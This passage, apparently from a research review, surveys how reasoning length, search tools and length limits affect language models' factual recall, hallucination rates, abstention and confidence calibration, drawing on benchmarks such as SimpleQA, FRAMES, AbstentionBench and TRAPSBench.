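true answer A → trained model M → reasoning text T → final answer R

Training is the only link between the model and the truth. After training, each new token depends on the model and the text so far. For a given model, the truth therefore has no further influence on the reasoning, or p(T | A, M) = p(T | M). The data-processing inequality states that information about A can only stay the same or shrink along such a chain:

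I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

This holds for a hundred tokens or a million, and also for many parallel attempts.

Fano's inequality then converts this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Let Pₑ be the probability that R is wrong, with an abstention counted as wrong. Imagine someone who sees R and still wants to know A. Finding out whether R is correct gives them at most 1 bit. If R is correct, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, at most log₂ m bits remain. On average, then,

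H(A | R) ≤ 1 + Pₑ log₂ m

The left side is the uncertainty left after seeing R, which equals log₂ m − I(A; R). Rearranging, and replacing I(A; R) with its upper limit I(A; M), gives

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

Whatever its reasoning budget, a model that stores nothing about a person's birthday has an error rate of at least 1 − 1/8.5, or 88%. If it stores 3 bits, that minimum falls to 1 − 4/8.5, or 53%.

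The bound is loose. A model that knows nothing about a birthday and guesses will be wrong 99.7% of the time, well above the bound of 88%. With 3 bits of information, the error rate depends on how the model distributes probability across the dates. A model that had narrowed the date down to 46 equally likely days would hold about 3 bits and still be wrong 98% of the time. To get its error rate close to 53%, a model with 3 bits would have to put a 47% probability on one day and spread the rest evenly over the others.

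The bound also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that all candidate answers are equally likely given the question and that the answer to one question gives no clue to another. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but nationalities don't, because a person's name can suggest their nationality and a model can do well by picking the most likely one. Zhao and colleagues give another version of the bound for candidates that aren't equally likely, which weakens as the answer becomes easier to guess.

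The same reasoning sets a minimum hallucination rate. Accuracy on the unknown birthday cannot exceed 12%, so the hallucination rate is at least the percentage of questions the model answers minus 12 points. A model that answers 20% of such questions must be wrong on at least 8% of them, and one that answers 90% must be wrong on at least 78%. Zhao and colleagues observe that longer reasoning makes some models answer more questions, but the theory doesn't explain why.

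A language model's memory is finite, so it may store only part of the information in a date it saw in training. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) analyzes a model with B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, each with K possible answers. If B/M is less than log₂ K, some errors are unavoidable even on facts the model has seen. A model with 3 million bits for a million birthdays has 3 bits for each, which is too few to specify a day of the year. The analysis treats these errors separately from errors about people who never appeared in the training data. In the same analysis, structure and reasoning reduce the number of facts a model must store. For example, a model that knows when someone was born and died can calculate their age at death instead of storing it.

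### The same model with and without a search tool

More computation should help again once the model can access the information it lacks. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of deliberately obscure puzzles. In one, the model must name the film discussed in a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

With a search tool, raising the reasoning effort increased accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, raising the effort made the model use almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its hallucination rate rose by over 10 points. The questions were information-limited without search, which the diffusion model represents as zero drift.

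Zhao and colleagues call questions answered with search "compute-limited". The label is only loosely accurate, because a model with more effort can also run more searches and so collect more evidence. The experiment shows that more effort helps when the model can find or use relevant documents, but it does not measure how much of the gain came from thinking harder about the same documents.

### The first few hundred tokens

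The information bound sets a ceiling but doesn't determine how soon a model reaches it. A flat accuracy curve could mean that the model never learned the missing facts, or that it had already recalled what it knew at the lowest budget. Comparing a little reasoning with none helps distinguish these possibilities. Zhao and colleagues did this for six models, whose reasoning on SimpleQA averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens.

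| SimpleQA | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Error rate among answered, without | Error rate among answered, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 92% | 91% |

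GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens, and its attempted answers became much more reliable. Raising the effort further did little for its accuracy, which fits the steep rise and plateau of an ordinary speed-accuracy curve. Gemini 2.5 Flash got more questions right mainly because it answered more of them, and its error rate barely changed. The two small Qwen3 models gained nothing, probably because they hold too few of these facts.

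The gains were larger on FRAMES, where a model has to combine facts. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% without reasoning to 64.9% with it. Part of this gain came from answering more questions, since GPT-5 abstained on 75% of them when it didn't reason, but the share of its answers that were correct also rose, from 58% to 81%. Both Qwen3 models roughly doubled their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.4 points. It already scored 50.4% without reasoning, perhaps because the prompt let it work through the question in its visible answer.

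One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and answered "Harold Macmillan". With 512, it continued to 1968 and correctly answered "Harold Wilson". Its longer reasoning listed the prime ministers of the 1960s, so the model had the necessary facts and needed only more tokens to combine them.

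### Facts a model holds but cannot reach directly

More surprisingly, single-fact questions can be compute-limited too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether models fail on such questions because they never stored the fact or because they can't retrieve it. To see if a model had stored a fact, they switched reasoning off, gave it the passage leading up to the fact, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To see if the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

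By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. As expected from the information bound, reasoning helped mostly with facts the models had stored.

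Reasoning also helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. Reasoning added 20.1 points for these facts, compared with 11.3 for facts from the most-read pages. Similarly, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a word on the tip of one's tongue, which thinking of related things can bring back.

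These results seem to conflict with the idea that SimpleQA failures are information-limited, but the tests differ. Frontier models with reasoning could recall all but 11% or 12% of the Wikipedia facts, while GPT-5 at low effort answered 41.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly. SimpleQA probably contains many more facts that the models store weakly or not at all. The passages may also have made some facts easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable ones. They compared reasoning with no reasoning, so their results don't show that a large budget is better than a small one.

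### Filler text and related facts

It is odd that reasoning helps a model recall a single date. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was that extra tokens allow extra computation regardless of their content. To isolate this effect, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then let the model answer.

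Repeating the meaningless text "Let me think." raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%. For a single attempt, most of the benefit of reasoning seems to have come without any useful content. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

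The other explanation was that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Without reasoning, Gemini named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped clearly more than filler of equal length.

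The contribution of related facts was clearer when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Ordinary reasoning remained better than filler by this measure, and its advantage over no reasoning often grew with the number of attempts. The measure shows which facts a model can recall at all, but it is less informative about what happens when a user gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right.

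Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on complex questions than on simple ones, which conflicts with the large gains on FRAMES. But only about a tenth of their SimpleQA questions needed more than one step, so the comparison was imprecise. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning can help a model both find a fact and combine it with others.

Models may not be using their reasoning as well as they could to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts, though the models don't need this instruction for mathematics. Training with rewards for correct answers also improved recall. A flat curve for today's models therefore results partly from how developers trained them to reason, and recall can improve within the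 information bound wherever a model has stored more than it retrieves.

### When the related facts are invented

When a model recalls related facts as it reasons, it may make some of them up. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in 100 reasoning attempts per question. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of attempts with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

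Hard questions produce both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates these differences. Among attempts at the same question, those with a false fact still did worse, though by a smaller margin. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the error. In a simulation, keeping only the attempts with verified facts raised SimpleQA accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, so a false fact at least helps identify attempts that are more likely to be wrong.

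Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without reasoning on trivia questions. Reasoning corrected 12.3% of all answers and changed another 5.4% from correct to wrong.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can learn facts it made up in its own reasoning during training, even when its final answers were correct. On 39 multiple-choice questions that offered both the true fact and the invented one, the model chose the true fact 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass through the training data. It chose the invented fact 8 times before and 14 times after.

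### Tasks that get worse with more reasoning

Accuracy can also fall with longer reasoning when the question includes all the necessary information. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to produce this effect, known as inverse scaling. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must work out how many fruits you have, which is always two.

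When questions contained irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its reasoning often included the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distraction was a piece of Python code, Claude Opus 4 dropped to about 80%, while o3 improved with a larger reasoning budget. On standard arithmetic tests, which were not designed to mislead, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

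Gema and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. They requested different budgets, and they also sampled five answers to each question with no budget and ranked them by length. The two methods sometimes gave very different results. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractions fell from 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest, but larger requested budgets produced no such fall. On logic puzzles, o3-mini improved with a larger budget, yet its longer answers to the same puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. A developer who saw only the comparison by answer length might wrongly cut the budget.

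The same caution applies to the inverted U, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports this shape for repeated answers to a fixed question, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports it on competition mathematics for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 93.3% for fairly short reasoning and was 44.4% for the longest tenth of its answers, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy barely declined. The models set their own reasoning lengths in all these cases.

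Wu and colleagues, in *When More Is Less* (2026), attribute the inverted U partly to accumulating errors. A simple model illustrates the idea. Suppose each step brings a model closer to a solution at rate r but also carries a risk u of a mistake it never corrects. After s steps,

accuracy = (1 − exp(−rs)) × exp(−us)

With r = 0.1 and u = 0.01, accuracy peaks at 72% after 24 steps and falls to 37% after 100. A more capable model with r = 0.2 peaks sooner, at 82% after 15 steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) cites another result from Wu and colleagues that agrees with this: more capable models do best when trained on shorter reasoning.

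Accumulating errors can't be the only cause. When Gekhman and colleagues varied the length of their filler text, the benefit on SimpleQA grew up to 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily up to 16,384. Repeating "Let me think." doesn't introduce false facts, so something else must have caused that decline. Perhaps the model was never trained on such long stretches of empty reasoning.

### Results from 2026 models

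Most of the models in these experiments are from 2025, and newer ones recall far more. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. With reasoning on, the strongest models gave at least one documented answer and no wrong ones about 97% of the time. Reasoning improved recall, but even the best model, Kimi K3, gave both documented answers on only 52.4% of questions.

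Evidence that longer reasoning increases errors is weaker for newer models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial grid worlds. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 7.2% without reasoning and about 8% with it. On questions about cause and effect, though, Sonnet's rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting. The benchmark doesn't test recall of stored facts, so it can't show whether the SimpleQA pattern has disappeared.

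*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer, because its questions are about things that don't exist. Reasoning models made up more answers than models without reasoning, but a larger reasoning budget did not make them do so more often. The gpt-oss-20b model, which had shown the largest increase on SimpleQA, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. However, its reasoning at medium and high effort often ran past the token limit, and responses cut off before the answer could not contain a made-up one.

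The available comparisons for the leading commercial models cover only the highest effort settings. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a closed-book test of specialist knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at its `max` effort setting and 67% at `xhigh`, the level below. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 57% at `xhigh` and 56% at `high`. GPT-6 Astra's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 43 at `xhigh` and 44 at `high` in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Differences of one point could easily be noise, so these models' scores seem to have levelled off by the lower of the two settings. The figures don't show how much accuracy the models would lose at low effort.

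## Length limits and the decision to answer or abstain

When a language model isn't sure of a fact, it can guess or abstain. Goldsmith and Koriat's account of how people report from memory also describes this choice. On that account, the model gives its most probable answer if its confidence is above a cut-off, and otherwise says "I don't know."

A length limit can affect a model's confidence, its cut-off for answering, and the answers it has room to give. Suppose a model's best guess at a composer's birthplace is Vienna, and it answers only if its confidence is above a cut-off of 50%. Less reasoning might lower its confidence from 60% to 40%, so that it abstains. An instruction to reply with only a city might lower the cut-off, because a refusal would break the requested format. A five-word cap leaves room for "I don't know" but not for an explanation that sources disagree between Vienna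 and Graz, so the model may pick one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two examples of questions with tight formats. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. The model lacked the information to answer, so it should have abstained. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", with no commentary, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, can spell out the word and count one D.

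### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence cut-off, t, in the prompt and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty comes from the same break-even calculation as for doubtful facts in a long answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t.

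With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering with 70% confidence has one of −0.2. (The paper's text gives the penalty for this case as 2, but that would put the cut-off at two thirds.)

Accuracy is the same rule with t = 0. A wrong answer then has no penalty, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true at every length. If a smaller reasoning budget lowers a model's confidence from 60% to 20%, a guess will be right less often, but abstaining still scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

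OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same research, shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini was two points more accurate, with 24% right, but got 75% wrong. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer (t = 0.5), which is in effect how Artificial Analysis scores its AA-Omniscience test, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. With a penalty of 3, they score −56 and −201. Abstaining on every question would score 0, which is better than either model under both penalties.

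### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA questions have correct answers, which a model may or may not know. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested abstention on questions that no model should answer definitively. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, of six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
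- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience
- the context lacks a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight
- the question doesn't make clear what the user wants to know

The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what couldn't be answered. A small language model labeled the responses and was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

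To find how training a model to reason affects abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, pairing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the researchers had made some questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. The reasoning models often invented the missing information.

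This comparison changes the model's training as well as the length of its reasoning. To isolate length, the researchers stopped s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 reasoning tokens and made it give a final response. Accuracy on answerable questions rose as the limit increased. Abstention did not improve on grade-school math problems with missing context, and it fell on another set of unanswerable math problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed.

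Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite answers. This is supported by results from Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, though not on questions with missing context, and then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. That stage applied in training the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

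The models' reasoning often expressed doubt even when the final answer did not. This could mean the models recognize the problem but still answer. The evidence is weak, though, because s1.1 learned to question itself frequently. When the labeling model also read the reasoning, it found more abstentions on answerable questions too.

### Shorter reasoning or better rewards

If longer reasoning reduces abstention, training a model to reason less might restore it. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They had found a similar gap in abstention between reasoning and ordinary models in most of the six model families they examined. The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, though they needed no more than about a quarter of that text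 to identify the missing information. People spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

The researchers trained four small reasoning models with three different rewards. One reward depended only on whether the response was correct. Another also subtracted 0.0001 points for each token beyond a minimum length. The third subtracted points for reasoning that continued after the model had noticed the missing information. If it noticed in sentence k of n, the penalty was

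0.5 × (n − k)/n

A model that detects the gap in sentence 10 loses 0.375 points if it continues to sentence 40, but 0.083 if it stops at sentence 12.

| Reward in training | Reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | −2 points |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 243 | −9 points |
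| Correctness and a penalty for continuing | 591 | −3 points |

All three rewards increased abstention. The reward for correctness alone increased it while shortening the reasoning by only 7%, so shorter reasoning was probably not the main cause. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all three rewards counted abstaining on those as correct. The simple length penalty made the reasoning much shorter, but it also reduced accuracy the most on questions the model should have answered.

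### Thinking helps some models abstain and not others

More reasoning doesn't reduce abstention in every model. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of short videos made with a physics simulator. One video in each pair shows what a model needs to answer a question. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, or the video stops before an unpredictable process, such as a tumbling die, has finished. The benchmark also has versions in which the question itself is unanswerable.

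The main score combines accuracy on the answerable videos with abstention on both kinds:

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

A model that always abstains scores zero, and so does one that never abstains. Three comparisons show the effect of reasoning on the correct abstention rate:

| Model | With little or no thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 49% |
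| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL | 38% | 29% |

False abstentions were at most 1.5% in all these conditions, so Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't simply become more reluctant to answer. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how developers trained the model to reason. The two Qwen versions had different training, so that comparison has the same weakness as the one between s1.1 and Qwen 2.5.

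The prompt made far more difference than thinking did. When the models were told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, correct abstentions rose from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking, while false abstentions rose from 1.5% to 4.2% and accuracy stayed at 72%. The same prompt reversed the Qwen result, with the thinking version abstaining correctly 74% of the time and the other version 66%. The thinking version was apparently no worse at recognizing missing evidence, but it was less likely to abstain without an instruction.

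A test of a smaller Qwen model supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a video was unanswerable. At best, it ranked an unanswerable video above an answerable one 91% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The model therefore had information about what it couldn't see, but often didn't use it in its answer.

### When the experimenter sets the cut-off

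In all these experiments, the model decided whether to answer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) instead studied selective question answering, in which a separate rule accepts or rejects each answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on 30 competition mathematics problems, using budget forcing to make each model reason for exactly a set number of tokens, from 500 to 8,000. They then calculated the probability the model had assigned to each answer and rejected answers below a cut-off of 50% or 95%. Every answer had three digits, so differences in answer length could not distort these probabilities.

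Without a confidence cut-off, accuracy rose with the reasoning budget, as usual. When the cut-off was high, no answer passed at the smallest budgets, and more passed as the budget grew. The average confidence of DeepSeek-R1-32B's correct answers also rose, so more reasoning made them easier to tell from the wrong ones.

The accuracy of the accepted answers sometimes fell at larger budgets, but this doesn't necessarily make the overall result worse. Suppose a model's accepted answers number five at a small budget, all correct, and 18 at a large one, of which 16 are correct. Accuracy among answered questions falls from 100% to 89%. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, the total score still rises from 5 to 14. If each error loses 20 points, the score falls to −24.

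Jurayj and colleagues used both of these penalties, which correspond to cut-offs of 50% and about 95% under the rule of Kalai and colleagues. The models performed about equally when errors carried no penalty, but with the lower penalty of 1 and a 95% cut-off, DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better at large budgets.

These results come from only two models and 30 problems, and every problem had an answer. Competition mathematics is also a subject where more reasoning usually helps.

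### Better information and worse decisions

More reasoning makes confidence more informative in one experiment and reduces abstention in another. An invented example shows how these results can be compatible. A model works on 100 questions, first with short reasoning and then with long reasoning.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess is right | 40 questions, 55% confidence | 60 questions, 90% confidence |
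| Best guess is wrong | 60 questions, 45% confidence | 40 questions, 60% confidence |
| Result with a 50% cut-off | 40 right, 0 wrong, 60 abstained | 60 right, 40 wrong, 0 abstained |
| Result with a 75% cut-off | 0 right, 0 wrong, 100 abstained | 60 right, 0 wrong, 40 abstained |

Longer reasoning widens the confidence gap between right and wrong answers from 10 points to 30, but it also raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers. If the cut-off stays at 50%, the model now answers every question and makes 40 errors. Raising the cut-off to 75% avoids all of those errors and keeps the 20 extra correct answers. In practice, the confidence levels of right and wrong answers overlap, so no cut-off works this well. But a model with a fixed cut-off can still make worse decisions after longer reasoning, even when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. This may partly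 explain why some models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments switched from abstaining to answering wrongly as they reasoned for longer.

Whether a rise in confidence is justified also depends on the kind of question. On a competition mathematics problem, confidence can rise because the model is getting closer to the solution. When a question leaves out a necessary number, no amount of reasoning will find the answer, and confidence that rises because the model has made up a value is misleading. The confidence cut-off in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment would catch such answers only if the model's confidence in them stayed low, which they didn't test.

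A developer who wants more abstentions could cut the reasoning budget, but in this example that would lose 20 correct answers. A higher cut-off would be better. A developer who can't see the model's probabilities can try to raise the cut-off with an instruction, as Pramono and colleagues did.

### Brevity instructions and abstention

There don't seem to be any experiments that directly test whether an instruction such as "be brief" changes how often a model abstains. Phare's score can't show such a change, because it counts correcting the false premise and admitting ignorance as the same kind of success. Hakim's experiment can't show one either, because its published short-answer prompts give the model no way to abstain. One of these prompts ends with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No".

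The closest test is Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026). They took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and removed the correct option from each. The model could choose one of the remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN", and the prompt told it to abstain if none was correct. One version of the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, and another said "Do not provide any explanation." The first two columns below show accuracy on the original questions, and the last two show abstention after the correct option was removed.

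| | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, no explanation | Abstention, with reasoning | Abstention, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 97.3% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 93.9% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 47.7% | 69.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 28.0% | 47.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 55.4% | 83.8% | 18.4% |

GPT-5 mini can reason before its visible answer, and the ban on explanations hardly affected it. The GPT-4.1 models have no hidden reasoning, so the ban stopped them from working through the question, and both accuracy and abstention fell. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. These models still had room to output the single word "ABSTAIN", but they had lost the computation that would have revealed that every option was wrong.

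The scoring rule may explain why these models didn't abstain more often when they couldn't work out the answer. Under the rule given in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, so guessing was worthwhile at any confidence above 20%. Even GPT-4.1 nano got 28% of the original questions right without explanation, so guessing was reasonable if it assumed that one of the options was correct.

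But models don't seem to follow such incentives closely. Kim and Jung allowed models to reason and varied the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points, which raises the break-even confidence from 11% to 33%. On questions that GPT-5 mini had reliably solved in their original form, it chose an invalid option about 13% of the time at every penalty. This is only a mild test of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, because a model that had solved the problem should have had almost no confidence in any remaining option. In one case, GPT-5 mini correctly calculated a sum as 1.58198, didn't find it among the options, and chose 1.618 as the closest.

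A plain instruction to abstain worked better than the penalty. When the prompt only gave the scores and said that abstaining was allowed, GPT-5 mini chose an invalid option on 23.5% of the questions it could solve, and Gemini 3.0 Flash on 31.2%. Telling them to abstain if no option was correct lowered these figures to 12.8% and 9.1%.

Answer format alone can also change how often a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on true-or-false questions but by only 1.2 points on multiple-choice ones. Adding random words such as "Triangular" instead had most of the same effect, so some of these apparent abstentions had little to do with uncertainty. A fair test of "be brief" would therefore need to offer the same one-word abstention option in the brief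 and neutral prompts, and to include answerable questions to show whether any extra abstentions were justified.

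## Length limits and calibration

When a language model answers a question it may get wrong, it can attach a confidence level to warn the reader. The warning helps only if the level is roughly right, and language models usually set it too high. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which every model was overconfident by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Length limits can change calibration without changing accuracy much. In one experiment, stopping a reasoning model early made its stated confidence much less reliable, although it answered nearly as many questions correctly. Results from making models reason for longer are mixed, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

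### How researchers obtain a confidence level

The simplest way is to ask the model. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose from ten labelled ranges, such as "Highly likely" for 80% to 90%. They also tried the labels without numbers, and numbers without ranges. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the format changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen more than fourfold:

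| Format of the confidence level | ECE, R1-Distill-Qwen | ECE, Qwen2.5-Instruct (no reasoning phase) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ranges | 0.042 | 0.129 |
| Labels only | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Any number | 0.184 | 0.195 |

Both models got 70% to 73% of the questions right in every format. The reasoning model's large advantage with labelled ranges almost disappeared when the models could give any number.

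ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC does this by giving the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. R1-Distill-Qwen's free numbers were too high overall, but they separated correct from wrong answers slightly better than its labelled ranges did, with an AUROC of 0.806 compared with 0.782. A developer can scale down numbers that are consistently too high, but scaling doesn't improve the separation.

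Token probabilities take up no room in the answer, but a confidence score that combines them over a whole response depends on the response's length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) showed this in *U-Space* with 24 easy questions, such as the color of snow. They made the model Gemma 4 count "1, 2, 3…" in its reasoning for up to 20,000 tokens before giving the same answer it had given without counting. That answer remained the model's most probable one, but scores that summed uncertainty over the tokens rose, while scores that averaged it fell toward the low uncertainty of the predictable counting.

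The third measure is agreement between repeated answers. A version called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Measuring agreement takes several times as much computation as generating a single answer, and it makes a model that repeats the same mistake look confident.

The meaning of a confidence estimate also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) elicits confidence both before and after the reasoning. The first estimate is about whether the model can solve the question, and the second is about whether this particular answer is right, so a difference between them is not necessarily an error.

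### Stopping before and after the natural end

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The main results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so the count may reflect only five models. The calibration advantage also appeared on trivia questions, where reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

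Researchers tested the effect of length by cutting off each model's reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens, and asking for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the text was kept. The ordinary models' calibration showed no such improvement with more of their step-by-step explanations, and sometimes it got worse.

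One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every cutoff. Its confidence rose after it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

The researchers then removed different kinds of text from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to see which ones mattered. On TriviaQA:

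| Reasoning the model could read | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
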